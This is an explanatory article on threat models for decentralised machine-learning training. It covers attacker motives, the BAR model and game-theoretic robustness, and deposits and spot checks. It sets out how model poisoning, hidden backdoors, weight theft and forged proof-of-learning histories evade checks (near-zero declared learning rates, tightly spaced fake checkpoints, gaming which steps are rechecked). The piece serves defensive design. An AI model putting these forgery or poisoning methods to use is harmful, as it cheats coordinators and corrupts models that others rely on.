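# Threat models for decentralised machine learning: what attackers want and which defences stop them

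## How decentralised training works and where it can be attacked

Decentralised machine learning means training or running a model on computers that belong to many independent parties, who need not know or trust one another. Most large models are trained in data centres, where one company owns thousands of processors and connects them with very fast links. Decentralised projects instead pool processors that universities, small firms and individuals already own, and connect them over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained this way. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model, with 8.6 billion parameters, that 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer graphics cards, worked on over 40 days.

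A data-centre operator can inspect its own machines, but in a decentralised run, participants called workers each compute part of the training on machines in their own homes and offices. A coordinator accepts, combines and pays for their results. It may be an ordinary server, a group of peers, or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). The coordinator usually receives only the messages that workers send, and a worker can send a message that doesn't match its assigned computation. Some workers do this to get paid without doing the work, and others do it to make the model fail.

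### A training step

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed sequence of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Each step begins with a forward pass, which runs a batch of examples through the network layer by layer. The values that one layer hands to the next are its activations. At the end, a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the output was. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these values is the gradient, and the optimiser moves every weight a small distance against it:

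θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · g

Here θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.20 becomes 0.48. Large runs repeat this many thousands of times, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so an error that the coordinator accepts stays in the model until later steps happen to correct it.

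### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism every worker holds a complete copy of the model and computes on its own portion of the data. The workers send their updates, and the coordinator combines them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write the general form as a weighted sum:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ)

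Each Δ is one worker's update, and each w is the influence the coordinator gives it. In a data centre, the update is the gradient, and workers exchange it at every step. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one such exchange would take tens of minutes over a home connection. Workers on the internet therefore often train alone for a while, then send the difference between their weights before and after, called a pseudo-gradient. In the Covenant-72B run, each worker took 30 local steps before sending a pseudo-gradient, which it compressed more than 146-fold.

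Attackers can target the update, Δ, because the coordinator receives it without seeing how it was computed. In a plain weighted sum, one worker can shift the total by any amount by sending a large enough number. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes malicious updates of this sort as model poisoning. Robust aggregation, a family of combining rules that limit the influence of extreme values, is a response to this weakness.

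Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages of a few consecutive layers. Each worker holds one stage, so nobody needs a machine large enough for the whole network. A batch passes through the stages in order, with each worker sending its activations to the next stage. After the last stage computes the loss, gradients with respect to the activations travel back along the same route. Each worker uses the gradients it receives to compute the gradient for its own weights, and that weight gradient never leaves its machine. In Agora, the messages pass through intermediaries called trainers, which hold no weights and pick an available worker at every stage.

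An attacker in a pipeline corrupts the values that other workers use in their computations. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SENTINEL* that a false activation corrupts the forward pass of every later stage and, through the loss, the backward pass of all stages, while a false activation gradient affects only the stages before it. The error can also grow as it spreads and become visible several stages later, at an honest worker that received bad input. Robust aggregation does not directly protect these messages, because it compares many updates to the same weights, whereas the next stage needs the activations for one particular batch and cannot replace them with an average over other batches.

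Agora combines the two methods by keeping several copies of each stage and averaging the copies' weights from time to time. A saboteur can therefore attack either the messages between stages or the average within a stage.

A third arrangement is to outsource single computations. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, point out that the overhead of reaching agreement leaves a whole blockchain network with roughly the computing power of one desktop computer. A smart contract that needs the output of a large model therefore has to get it from outside machines. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, study a larger job, in which a model owner pays a provider to train an existing model further. The provider might save money by skipping part of the data or computing at lower precision, or it might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the owner's ordinary tests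 are unlikely to reveal.

When work is outsourced, an attacker can return a false result, and the coordinator has trouble detecting it because honest results also differ. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the same program can produce slightly different results on two different graphics cards. The coordinator therefore has to accept small differences, and an attacker can try to keep false results close enough to the correct ones to be accepted.

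### How workers get results accepted and earn their pay

The coordinator needs a rule for deciding which results to accept. It can test whether an update improves the model, compare several workers' answers on the same task, or recompute a sample of the work. Gauntlet, the payment system that Lidin and colleagues (2025) built, relies mainly on testing. A validator, a participant who judges the others, measures the loss with and without a given worker's update. It keeps a running score for each worker and posts it on a blockchain, which pays out tokens based on the scores. Su and colleagues use recomputation. The owner sets the reward aside in advance, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches of the training, and the provider receives the money only if every replayed stretch passes.

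The rule for accepting a worker's contribution usually determines both the worker's pay and its influence on the model. An attacker who wants unearned pay therefore has to get past the same rule as one who wants to steer the model.

Strict checks also create a weakness. If the coordinator throws out a whole round whenever the answers lie too far apart, an attacker can submit a slightly inconsistent value every time and leave the system with no output, as Akbari Nodehi and colleagues note. The system then loses liveness, the property that it keeps producing accepted results. A cheat earns nothing from this, but a saboteur achieves the goal of halting the training.

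### Open entry, deposits and false identities

A permissionless system lets anyone join without an identity check. Gauntlet is permissionless because anyone with an internet connection can register and contribute without approval. Other projects, including INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accept only contributors on a whitelist. *Covenant-72B* draws this contrast with those two models, which were also trained over the internet, but earlier.

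Avraham and colleagues use the word "permissionless" more loosely. In their run, a central service called the Authorizer can check each machine's hardware, connection and software before admitting it. Every machine must also authenticate itself and receives a credential that expires, so the operator can remove a misbehaving machine by not renewing its credential. A network with no identity check has less control over its members, because a worker it expels can return under a new name.

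Deposits let a network fine workers who cheat. Each worker locks up money in advance, called its stake, and the system confiscates some or all of it if it detects cheating. This is called slashing. Without a deposit, a worker caught cheating loses only the reward, say 10 tokens. If the rules also slash 40 tokens of stake, that worker ends up 50 tokens worse off than one whose result passed.

Deployed systems usually slash only part of an operator's stake. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) attributes this to the false alarms that checks sometimes raise, since full slashing would wipe out an honest operator's entire deposit on each mistake. Slashing also takes effect only when the blockchain executes the relevant transaction in a finalised block. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes how a large enough group of the chain's own validators could block that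 transaction until they had withdrawn their money.

Open entry also allows the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed why this is so damaging to systems that rely on redundancy. If a coordinator gives one task to three workers and takes the majority answer, the redundancy offers no protection when the same person runs all three. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of dishonest identities, and each dishonest party can present g identities, then it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of dishonest parties. For example, a system built to withstand 30% dishonest identities fails once slightly more than 3% of parties are dishonest, if each can pass as ten.

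Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out a Sybil attack under realistic conditions. A network can require each identity to prove that it commands some resource, such as computing power, but a party with ten times the minimum can pass as ten identities. If the tests take place at different times, the same hardware can serve for any number of identities. Requiring a deposit for each identity is a similar test, with money as the resource. Money locked behind one identity cannot back another at the same time, but a rich attacker can still buy as many identities as it can afford.

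### What a threat model states

A claim that a system is secure means little without a description of the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, can do, and knows, and what share of the participants it controls.

NIST sorts attacks on predictive AI systems by aim into availability breakdown (stopping the system from working), integrity violation (making it produce the attacker's results) and privacy compromise (extracting data or the model). Paying workers adds another aim, being paid without doing the work, and a worker with this aim may not want any of the other three. A threat model also states which messages, data and software the attacker can alter, and whether it can read other workers' messages before sending its own. The attacker's knowledge of the checks matters most. An attacker that knows the checking rule can shape its message to pass, and one that also knows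 which pieces of work the coordinator will recheck can do those honestly and cheat on the rest.

An attacker's influence depends on where its workers are placed as well as how many it has. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that attackers hold less than half of the workers at every stage of a pipeline. In a run with seven stages of ten workers each, an attacker with six workers controls under 9% of all workers, but the assumption fails if all six are in the same stage. It therefore matters whether workers choose their own stage or the coordinator assigns it.

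Su and colleagues adopt a model of outsourced training in which the provider performs all of the training and controls its own hardware and records. The provider knows the task and the checking rule, but cannot predict which stretches of training the committee will replay. They also assume that a majority of the committee is honest and that the provider acts to maximise its expected payoff. If that last assumption is false, the committee can still replay the work and find discrepancies, but the deposit may no longer deter cheating.

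A small example shows how an attacker's aim changes the effect of an attack. Ten workers train a model by data parallelism, and their updates count equally. For one model weight, nine honest workers send an update of 0.2. The tenth worker knows the rules, can read the others' uploads before the round closes, and can send any number. If it wants the reward without the work, it copies a neighbour's 0.2. The average stays at 0.2, training continues, and the coordinator pays for work that worker didn't do. If it wants to wreck the run, it sends −100. The average becomes (9 × 0.2 − 100) / 10 = −9.82, so the weight moves in the wrong direction, about 49 times as far as it should. Lidin and colleagues (2025) list both copied updates and single oversized updates among the dangers that an open network faces.

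A limit on the size of updates blocks the update of −100 but not the copied update, which a test for duplicates would catch. That test does not detect an original update, however large. A deposit can make copying unprofitable, but a saboteur may be willing to lose it. A defence that works against one aim therefore has to be checked against attackers with other aims.

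## Classifying attackers by what they want

The BAR model (Byzantine, Altruistic, Rational) is a common way to sort participants by motive. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) proposed it in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* for services without a central authority, such as a group of people who back up one another's files.

Earlier work on fault tolerance divided machines into correct and faulty ones, and guaranteed that a system would work as long as the number of faulty ones stayed below a set limit. That guarantee may not apply if every participant can gain by cheating, because all of them may then count as faulty. Models that consider only selfish behaviour assume that everyone pursues their own interest, so a single broken machine that acts against its owner's interest can invalidate the analysis. The BAR model therefore allows for three classes of participant.

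Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly, even when they would gain by breaking it. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, think "obedient" is a better name, because "altruistic" suggests generosity and these participants just do what the designer asks.

Rational participants maximise a utility function that the designer knows. It equals the benefits they get from the service minus their costs, which include computing, storage, bandwidth, electricity and the threat of fines. They break the rules only if that leaves them better off, and in a tie they comply, because modifying the software takes effort. This class corresponds to the reward-seeking attacker.

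Byzantine participants may do anything for any reason. Some have misconfigured or hacked machines. Others pursue a goal that the designer's utility function doesn't include, such as harming the system or its users.

A protocol for this mixed population is incentive-compatible if every rational participant does best by following it exactly. BAR tolerance is a looser standard, under which rational participants may take shortcuts, but the shortcuts never endanger safety or liveness. Aiyer and colleagues built a BAR-tolerant backup service, and *BAR Gossip* (Li, Clement and colleagues, 2006) presents a BAR-tolerant system for streaming data between peers. The backup service needs no altruistic members and tolerates up to (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members in a group of n, or 10 in a group of 32.

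This guarantee does not automatically extend to an open training network. Aiyer and colleagues assume that a trusted authority controls who joins and that each member has only one identity. This rules out Sybil attacks and makes it plausible that the number of Byzantine members stays within a limit. They also assume that rational members don't collude, and they count any who do as Byzantine. If 11 members of the group of 32 colluded only to save disk space, they would therefore exceed the limit, even though none of them wanted to harm anyone.

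### The attacker's payoff

For any course of action, a participant's payoff has four parts:

payoff = reward − computing cost − expected penalty + outside gain

The reward is the average payment from the system, allowing for the chance that the coordinator rejects the result. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the deposit at stake. Outside gain covers everything the participant gets from elsewhere, including the satisfaction of seeing the project fail.

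Suppose a task pays 10 tokens and costs 4 tokens to compute, so honest work earns 6. A worker who submits a made-up result saves the 4 tokens. If checks detect the fake 20% of the time, faking earns 8 tokens on average, more than honest work. If the worker also loses a deposit of 40 tokens when caught, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8 tokens, which reduces the average payoff from faking to zero.

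A rational worker, whose outside gain is zero, therefore fakes the result if there is no deposit and does the work if there is one. An altruistic worker does the work either way. A saboteur who would pay 50 tokens to get one harmful result accepted, and who succeeds 80% of the time, has an average outside gain of 40 tokens. The attack still yields 40 tokens after the penalty. The deposit would have to exceed 210 tokens to make honest work the saboteur's better choice.

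The designer chooses the reward and the deposit, and can estimate the computing cost, but usually has no way to find out the 50. Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, note that Byzantine participants may also be maximising some utility function, but reserve the word "rational" for those who maximise their direct payoff from the game. In terms of the formula, the designer can estimate everything that motivates a rational participant. A person who accepts a large enough bribe no longer fits this definition, but is just as calculating as before. The formula doesn't describe a broken machine, because the machine's behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone gains.

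### Aims in machine learning

Two attackers can send the same bad update during training for different reasons, and even attackers with similar motives can want opposite effects on the model.

| Attacker | Where the gain comes from | What the attacker wants the model to be |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider or fraudster | Reward without the computing cost | Good enough that payments continue |
| Competitor | A lead over the other participants | Good for itself, worse for its rivals |
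| Saboteur | The damage, or a profit from it | Bad, or never finished |
| Backdoor planter | Later use of the hidden behaviour | Good on every ordinary test |
| Weight thief | A private copy to use or sell | Good |

Free-riders and fraudsters are the only attackers in the table who need no gain from outside the project. They copy another worker's update, invent one, or claim more work than they did. They have no reason to harm the model, and some reason to avoid harming it if the project pays in tokens that would lose value if the project failed.

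Competitors join because they want the model itself. Several firms might train a model together on their customers' data, but each would prefer a model that works best for its own customers. A bigger payment from the system may not change that preference, because each firm makes its profit in its own market.

In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of one of its language models. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as an example of a malicious trainer and reports that it led to a huge loss. ByteDance wasn't paying the intern to ruin a model, so the motive was something other than the pay. The case is poor evidence of how often strangers would attack an open network, because it happened inside one company, which knew the attacker's identity as a permissionless network wouldn't. The paper's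 own mechanism aims at incentive security, which means making it unprofitable to cheat to save computation. The paper separately discusses attackers who ignore profit.

Like saboteurs, attackers who plant backdoors don't care about the reward, but they need the training to succeed because nobody deploys a model that fails its tests. They may work honestly most of the time and send updates that lower the loss. A check that catches saboteurs by looking for updates that make the model worse can therefore miss the backdoor.

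### Stealing the weights

An attacker who wants to steal the model's weights may do so without sending any false messages. In data parallelism every worker already holds the whole model, so there is nothing left to steal. The threat arises when the project splits the model into pipeline stages and wants to keep the full set of weights from everyone. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that training a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which contributors could recover by charging for access. A participant who obtains all the weights can use or sell the model without paying them.

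Splitting the model doesn't prevent this. A thief can work honestly at one stage, save the weights, leave, and come back under a new name in the hope of landing in another stage. Let p be the thief's share of all machines, R the number of copies of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps. While it is still small, the chance of having visited every stage is about

(p · R · T)^S

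Suppose a thief controls one machine in a thousand, and the model is split into seven stages with ten copies each. The thief's chance of obtaining all seven stages within 10 steps is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. Within 20 steps, it is 128 times as high. The attack becomes practical after roughly 1/(pR) steps, where p is the thief's share of the machines and R is the number of copies of each stage. Here that is 100 steps, and training runs last much longer.

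The defence repeatedly changes the weights at the boundaries between stages without changing the model's output. As a simplified example, suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 3 and the next begins by multiplying by 4, so together they multiply by 12. The protocol draws a random number, say 2, then multiplies the earlier weight by it and divides the later one by it. The weights become 6 and 2, and their product is still 12. At the next change it draws 5, and the weights become 30 and 0.4. A thief who saved the 6 from the earlier stage and later copied the 0.4 has a model that multiplies by 2.4 instead of 12.

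In a real network the weights are matrices, and the random number becomes an invertible matrix M. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first of the next, the protocol replaces V with VM and U with M⁻¹U. The two machines then delete M. The thief would need the product of all the matrices used in between to make pieces from different times fit together. A newcomer might learn the latest matrix, so the protocol also makes anyone who rejoins wait for two changes.

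For a transformer, the network design behind most language models, Long and colleagues put the remaining chance of theft at about (T − 2)(3pR)^S. The thief from the example would have about a two in ten million chance of succeeding after 10,000 steps. More time helps the thief much less than before, because it has to collect all seven stages at almost the same moment.

Applying 10,000 such changes to two small language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, moved their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, by less than 0.01. The method made training take 1.6% longer. Repairing mismatched pieces by training them further took at least 60% of the text needed to train a model from scratch, so a thief able to do that much training could still save up to 40%. The scheme also assumes that no attacker has enough machines to occupy all stages at once. It does not prevent sabotage,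 because a saboteur can send false activations without knowing anyone else's weights.

### How papers draw the lines

Papers on paid training rarely use this list of aims, and their categories overlap in ways that make their guarantees hard to compare.

*iDML* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies devices, such as phones, that train models for one another when they meet. It distinguishes incentive mechanism attacks, in which someone tries to collect a reward with fake or useless training, from learning attacks, which disrupt the learning itself. Learning attacks include evasion (inputs made to fool a finished model), poisoning (contaminated training data) and exploratory attacks (recovering information about the training data from the model). The division between incentive and learning attacks roughly follows motive, since only the incentive attacker is after the reward.

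Yu and colleagues consider poisoning the most relevant of the learning attacks and mention backdoors only when they review earlier defences. Their system handles fake work and poisoning the same way. Participants vote on whether a contribution improves accuracy, and those whose contributions keep failing are punished and eventually drop out. This is a reasonable defence against useless work and crude poisoning, but a contribution that improves accuracy and also carries a backdoor would pass the vote.

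Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) classify threats by action in *DICE*, a system for adapting existing models to new tasks. Workers train on their private data and send updates, which validators test and combine. The threat model lists poisoning, fraud and failure to respond. Fraud means copying others' updates or test results to claim a reward. Failure to respond covers crashes and network faults as well as deliberate silence, so this category includes people with no aim at all.

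Lin and colleagues describe all participants as "self-interested, yet rational", but define poisoning as sending bad updates or results in order to degrade the model. A worker that is rational in the BAR sense would do that only if the system somehow rewarded it. A poor update might take less work to produce, in which case the worker is free-riding and the damage is a side effect, or damaging the model might lower a rival's reward. Otherwise, the worker gains something from outside the system, and we can no longer tell from the size of the system's rewards and fines whether it will attack. Lin and colleagues also have validators test the updates and vote on the results. These tests can stop a poisoner whatever its motive, including outside gain, which the argument from incentives doesn't cover.

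*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a design for paying workers through a blockchain, considers a similar mixture of motives. Its main adversary is the aggregator, the coordinator that combines updates and decides on rewards. The aggregator may announce one set of rewards and record another, or refuse to pay out. *SettleFL* assumes that workers maximise their own reward and leave as soon as they detect such cheating, so they lose at most one payment. But it adds that workers may send incorrect updates, or may challenge an outdated record "to disrupt the system or extract undeserved rewards".

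Someone who challenges for money will stop once failed challenges cost more than successful ones bring in, but someone who wants to disrupt may carry on. Liang and colleagues also exclude model theft from their analysis and leave the scoring of updates to a separate system. Their protocol can guarantee that a worker receives its promised reward, but if the scoring system gave a poisoned update a high score, the protocol would reward the poisoner just as reliably.

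### When selfish participants break a fault-tolerant protocol

A protocol may tolerate any behaviour by a minority of participants and still fail because the majority saves effort. *BAR Primer*, by Clement, Li and colleagues (2008), showed that a classic protocol by Dolev and Strong can fail this way. Calling selfish participants "rational" can hide this problem when the protocol also depends on them.

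The protocol solves a broadcast problem in which a leader sends a value to everyone, and all non-faulty participants must end up with the same value, or all conclude that the leader is faulty. It tolerates up to f Byzantine participants and runs for f + 1 rounds. Each participant who receives a value signs it and forwards it to everyone who, as far as they can tell, hasn't signed it yet. This guarantees agreement and uses as few messages as possible.

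A selfish participant can send fewer messages than the protocol requires. It knows that at most f others are Byzantine, so if f + 1 participants have the value, at least one of them is honest and will forward it to the rest. It therefore sends the value to just enough participants for f + 1 to have it. With 100 participants and f = 2, it forwards 2 messages instead of 98. If only one participant does this, the guarantee still holds, because others forward the value. The selfish participant loses nothing and sends fewer messages, so following the protocol isn't a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

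If all the non-Byzantine participants reason this way, agreement can fail even when the number of Byzantine participants is within the permitted limit and they only stay silent. For example, a group might have five participants, two of them Byzantine. The leader sends its value to three others, who happen to be the Byzantine pair and a selfish participant, Paula. Paula believes that she and the leader already have the value, so she forwards it to two more participants, who happen to be the same pair. The remaining participant, Quentin, receives nothing. The leader and Paula accept the value, while Quentin concludes that the leader is faulty.

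Clement and colleagues repaired the protocol by removing the savings from deviating. In each broadcast, every participant must send exactly two messages to every other, using dummies if it has nothing to forward. The others permanently shun anyone who sends too few, which eventually creates extra work for the shunned participant. Nobody can then gain by deviating alone, as long as the service is worth more than the messages it requires. However, Abraham and colleagues (2011) point out that protocols of this kind waste bandwidth on garbage data and don't let members come and go, which would be a serious restriction for a network of home computers.

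### Protection against coalitions and faults together

A Nash equilibrium only considers one participant changing course at a time, and it assumes that everyone else sticks to the plan. Neither assumption is safe in an open network. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper with the same main title, covers both coalitions and unpredictable participants in a single definition.

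A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k participants can gain by deviating together. It is t-immune if nothing that up to t participants do can make the others worse off. Small games show that a system can have one property without the other. Suppose everyone earns 1 if all players choose 0. If exactly two players choose 1, those two earn 2 each and the rest earn nothing. In every other case, nobody earns anything. A single player who switches to 1 loses, but two who switch together gain, so everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium but isn't 2-resilient.

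In another game, players at a bargaining table each earn 2 if everyone stays. If anyone leaves, those who leave earn 1 and those who stay earn nothing. No coalition can improve on 2, so "everyone stays" resists coalitions of any size below the whole group. But a single player who leaves for no good reason reduces everyone else's payoff to zero, so the plan isn't even 1-immune.

(k,t)-robustness joins the two ideas. For every coalition C of at most k members and every separate group T of at most t unpredictable ones, and whatever T does, it requires for each member i of C:

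uᵢ(C follows the plan, T does anything) ≥ uᵢ(C deviates, T does the same thing)

Here uᵢ is the payoff of member i, and everyone outside C and T follows the plan. In the 2006 version, a deviation succeeds if even one coalition member gains. Abraham and colleagues (2006) chose this rule because one player may have hijacked several machines and not care what happens to the others. The same reasoning applies to a Sybil attacker with ten identities, who can accept losses on nine of them so that the tenth gains.

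Under this definition, participants never regret following the plan, even after they learn who the saboteurs were and what they did. That suits people who can't tell in advance who will misbehave. But *Regret-freedom isn't free* (Wong, Levy and colleagues, 2011) proved that no useful system can meet the definition if sending messages uses any resources and a sender can't prove that it sent them.

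The proof starts from the fact that in any system that does something useful, somebody has to send the first message. If the recipient has crashed and will never respond, the sender would have been better off not sending it, and nobody else could have noticed the difference. The sender therefore regrets following the plan in at least one case, and (k,t)-robustness allows none. Abraham and colleagues could achieve (k,t)-robustness for problems such as secret sharing because they assumed that payoffs depend only on the outcome, so sending messages doesn't reduce them.

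Wong and colleagues compare the requirement to car insurance. Buying insurance can be rational even if the car is never stolen and the driver would have saved money without it. They therefore propose that participants do what is best given their expectations about Byzantine behaviour. These expectations can be probabilities, or participants can prepare for the worst case, as Aiyer and colleagues had already assumed they would.

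Worst-case reasoning does allow cooperation. In one of their examples, n participants send each other messages every round, and each earns a benefit b if at least q others contribute to it. A message costs γ to send and γ to receive. Participants stop contributing to anyone who has failed to contribute to them, and stop altogether if more than t others have done so. If they value each round at δ times the one before, cooperation by individuals is stable when

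b/γ ≥ [2(n − 1) − (1 − δ²)(q + t)] / δ²

With ten participants, q = 5, t = 2 and δ = 0.9, the benefit has to be at least 20.6 times the cost of a message. Full cooperation costs each participant 18 times that amount per round, so the benefit only needs to exceed the cost of cooperating by about 14% for the threat of losing future benefits to keep participants cooperating.

Designers can also tolerate small incentives to deviate from the protocol. Abraham and colleagues (2011) describe a streaming system in which nobody can gain more than 10% by deviating. Many people wouldn't install modified and possibly malicious software for so small a gain, and the looser requirement allowed the designers to let participants join and leave.

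### BAR Nash equilibrium

Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina turned the worst-case approach into a general concept for populations with all three classes. In a BAR Nash equilibrium, the altruistic participants follow the protocol and each rational participant i chooses the strategy sᵢ that maximises

min over Byzantine behaviour of uᵢ(sᵢ, the other rational strategies, the protocol, Byzantine behaviour)

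No rational participant can then raise its guaranteed payoff by changing strategy alone. Unlike a (k,t)-robust equilibrium, this kind of equilibrium exists in a large class of games, including every game with finitely many participants and actions if participants may choose their actions at random.

Their example is a company with two servers. The slow one is worth 1 to each employee who uses it. The fast one is worth 2, but crashes and is worth nothing if more than ten people connect. With three Byzantine employees, seven rational ones use the fast server and the others stay on the slow one. If an eighth joined the fast server, the three Byzantine employees could crash it by connecting too. If the Byzantine employees stay away, somebody on the slow server will regret not using the fast one, so the arrangement isn't (k,t)-robust, but it is the best that a cautious employee can do.

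An equilibrium that holds for exactly three Byzantine participants isn't much help to a designer who doesn't know how many there are. Reynouard and colleagues therefore call an equilibrium locally stable if it still holds after small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational participants, and globally stable if it holds for all numbers up to stated limits. They applied these tests to the verifier's dilemma, a problem that also affects anyone paid to check training results.

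In many blockchains, validators check a proposed block of transactions and endorse it if it is valid. The chain accepts a block once it has Q endorsements. Each endorser of an accepted block earns a reward r, checking costs c, and every validator loses a large amount L if the chain accepts an invalid block. If most validators are honest, they propose valid blocks and reject invalid ones without help from selfish validators. If r is 10 and c is 1, a selfish validator then earns 10 by endorsing every block unseen, but only 9 by checking first.

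A selfish validator benefits from checking a block only if its own vote might let an invalid block through. In the standard protocol, this requires exactly Q − 1 Byzantine validators, and one more would break the chain. Fault-tolerant design tries to prevent any single vote from mattering that much, but this also removes a selfish validator's reason to check. Reynouard and colleagues found that honest checking is almost never an equilibrium in the standard protocol, while blind endorsement is a globally stable one.

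Fines for endorsing invalid blocks make honesty locally stable only if there are enough Byzantine validators to propose such blocks. When everyone proposes valid blocks, blind endorsers never pay a fine. The researchers therefore added trap blocks, deliberately invalid blocks that randomly chosen proposers may submit. Blind endorsement becomes unprofitable once the share of traps exceeds (r + c) divided by the fine. With a fine of 1,000, traps need to make up just over 1.1% of blocks. Honest checking is then globally stable as long as there are at most n − Q Byzantine validators, or 33 for 100 validators and a quorum of 67. A larger group could get every block rejected by refusing to endorse, and selfish validators would then stop checking too, because rejected blocks pay nothing.

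Even with fines and traps, doing nothing often remains an equilibrium, because nobody gains by checking and endorsing blocks when no one else does. The guarantee also doesn't cover coalitions. Selfish validators could appoint one member to check each block and tell the others, which saves more as the group grows. A saboteur who joined and became the checker could get the whole group to endorse an invalid block. Paying part of each fine to whoever reports the offence gives members a reason to betray the group. This is enough to break up the group in a single round, but over many rounds a member may prefer the continued savings to a one-off reward.

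## Making cheating unprofitable with spot checks and deposits

A coordinator that pays for training can make cheating less profitable by catching more cheats or by fining them more heavily. The obvious way to catch them is to repeat the training run, but that takes a lot of compute. A spot check takes less because a verifier, a participant who checks workers' results, repeats only a small part of the run and accepts or rejects the whole run on that basis.

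### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a spot check that would let a model's owner prove they had trained the model and let a coordinator check outside workers.

Every k steps, the worker saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and it records the data it used in between. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains for k steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the worker's next checkpoint. Rounding makes an exact match unlikely, so the verifier accepts the step if

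d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here W is the worker's checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance. To save computation, the verifier repeats only the few largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training moves in small steps, while a forged history would probably contain a large jump.

Forging a training history was supposed to take at least as much computation as training the model. Jia and colleagues argued that this held for running the training backwards from a finished model and for the other forgeries they considered, but they did not prove it for every possible forgery.

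Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published an attack that needs less computation, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The forger has a finished model, perhaps a stolen one, and needs a training history that leads to it. The forger draws starting weights from the required distribution and rearranges them to lie as near as possible to the finished weights. Next, the forger places checkpoints between the starting and finished weights, so close together that neighbours differ by less than δ, and slightly alters the training data so that training on it hardly changes the weights. A verifier who repeats a step then gets weights almost identical to the ones the step started from, and these are within δ of the next checkpoint.

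Each forged step takes about 31 gradient computations, but a forger needs far fewer steps than honest training. Honest training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, took 78,000 gradient computations, so by this count a forgery saves work if it has fewer than about 2,500 steps. In timed experiments the limit was nearer 4,000 steps, and a forgery needed only about 1,000 to pass the check.

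Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, pointed out that this attack needs a loose tolerance and widely spaced checkpoints, both of which the verifier controls. They also found two simpler attacks. In one, the forger again places its checkpoints close together, but declares a learning rate of almost zero. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and each checkpoint is 0.001 away from the next. When the verifier repeats a step, the weights barely move, so its result is about 0.001 away from the forger's next checkpoint and passes. The forger does no training, and the attack worked even when the verifier repeated every step.

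The other attack exploits the rule for choosing which steps to check. If the verifier checks the five largest updates per epoch, the forger computes five real updates with a high learning rate and fills the rest of the epoch with fake checkpoints that are closer together, so the verifier checks only the real updates.

A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped all the known attacks, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop new ones. A proof would require knowing precisely how rounding noise behaves during training, so that the verifier could set the tolerance as tight as honest work allows. A verifier who repeats only some steps would also need to know that an error anywhere in the run must show up in those steps. Even then, somebody who knows the finished weights might be able to construct a genuine training path to them with less computation than the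 original training took. Fang and colleagues tried this and failed, but the question remains open in learning theory. They concluded that nobody can currently prove a scheme of this kind robust. Cryptographic proofs of training avoid these problems, but require far more computation than the training itself.

### Incentive security

Zhao and colleagues responded by setting a lower standard. Byzantine security would require the check to work whatever the worker wants. Under incentive security, the verifier may miss some cheating, as long as every way of cheating earns less on average than honest work. Zhao and colleagues first describe a protocol for a verifier whom everyone trusts:

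1. The task fixes the data, the learning rate and all other settings. The protocol computes a random seed from the previous block of a blockchain and the worker's identity, and this seed determines the order in which the worker uses the data.
2. The worker trains in T stages and saves the weights after each one. It publishes a hash of every checkpoint, a short fingerprint that ties it to those weights without revealing them.
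3. The verifier then chooses α of the T stages at random.
4. For each chosen stage, the worker sends the weights from before and after. The verifier compares them with the hashes, retrains the stage with the same seed and compares the results.
5. If every chosen stage matches, the worker receives the reward R. If any stage fails, it receives nothing and may lose a deposit of γR.

The worker must publish its hashes before it learns which stages the verifier will check, so it can't train only those stages. The fixed settings also block the earlier forgeries, because the forger can no longer declare a tiny learning rate or alter the data. Nor can the worker reuse a model trained earlier, because that training followed a different seed.

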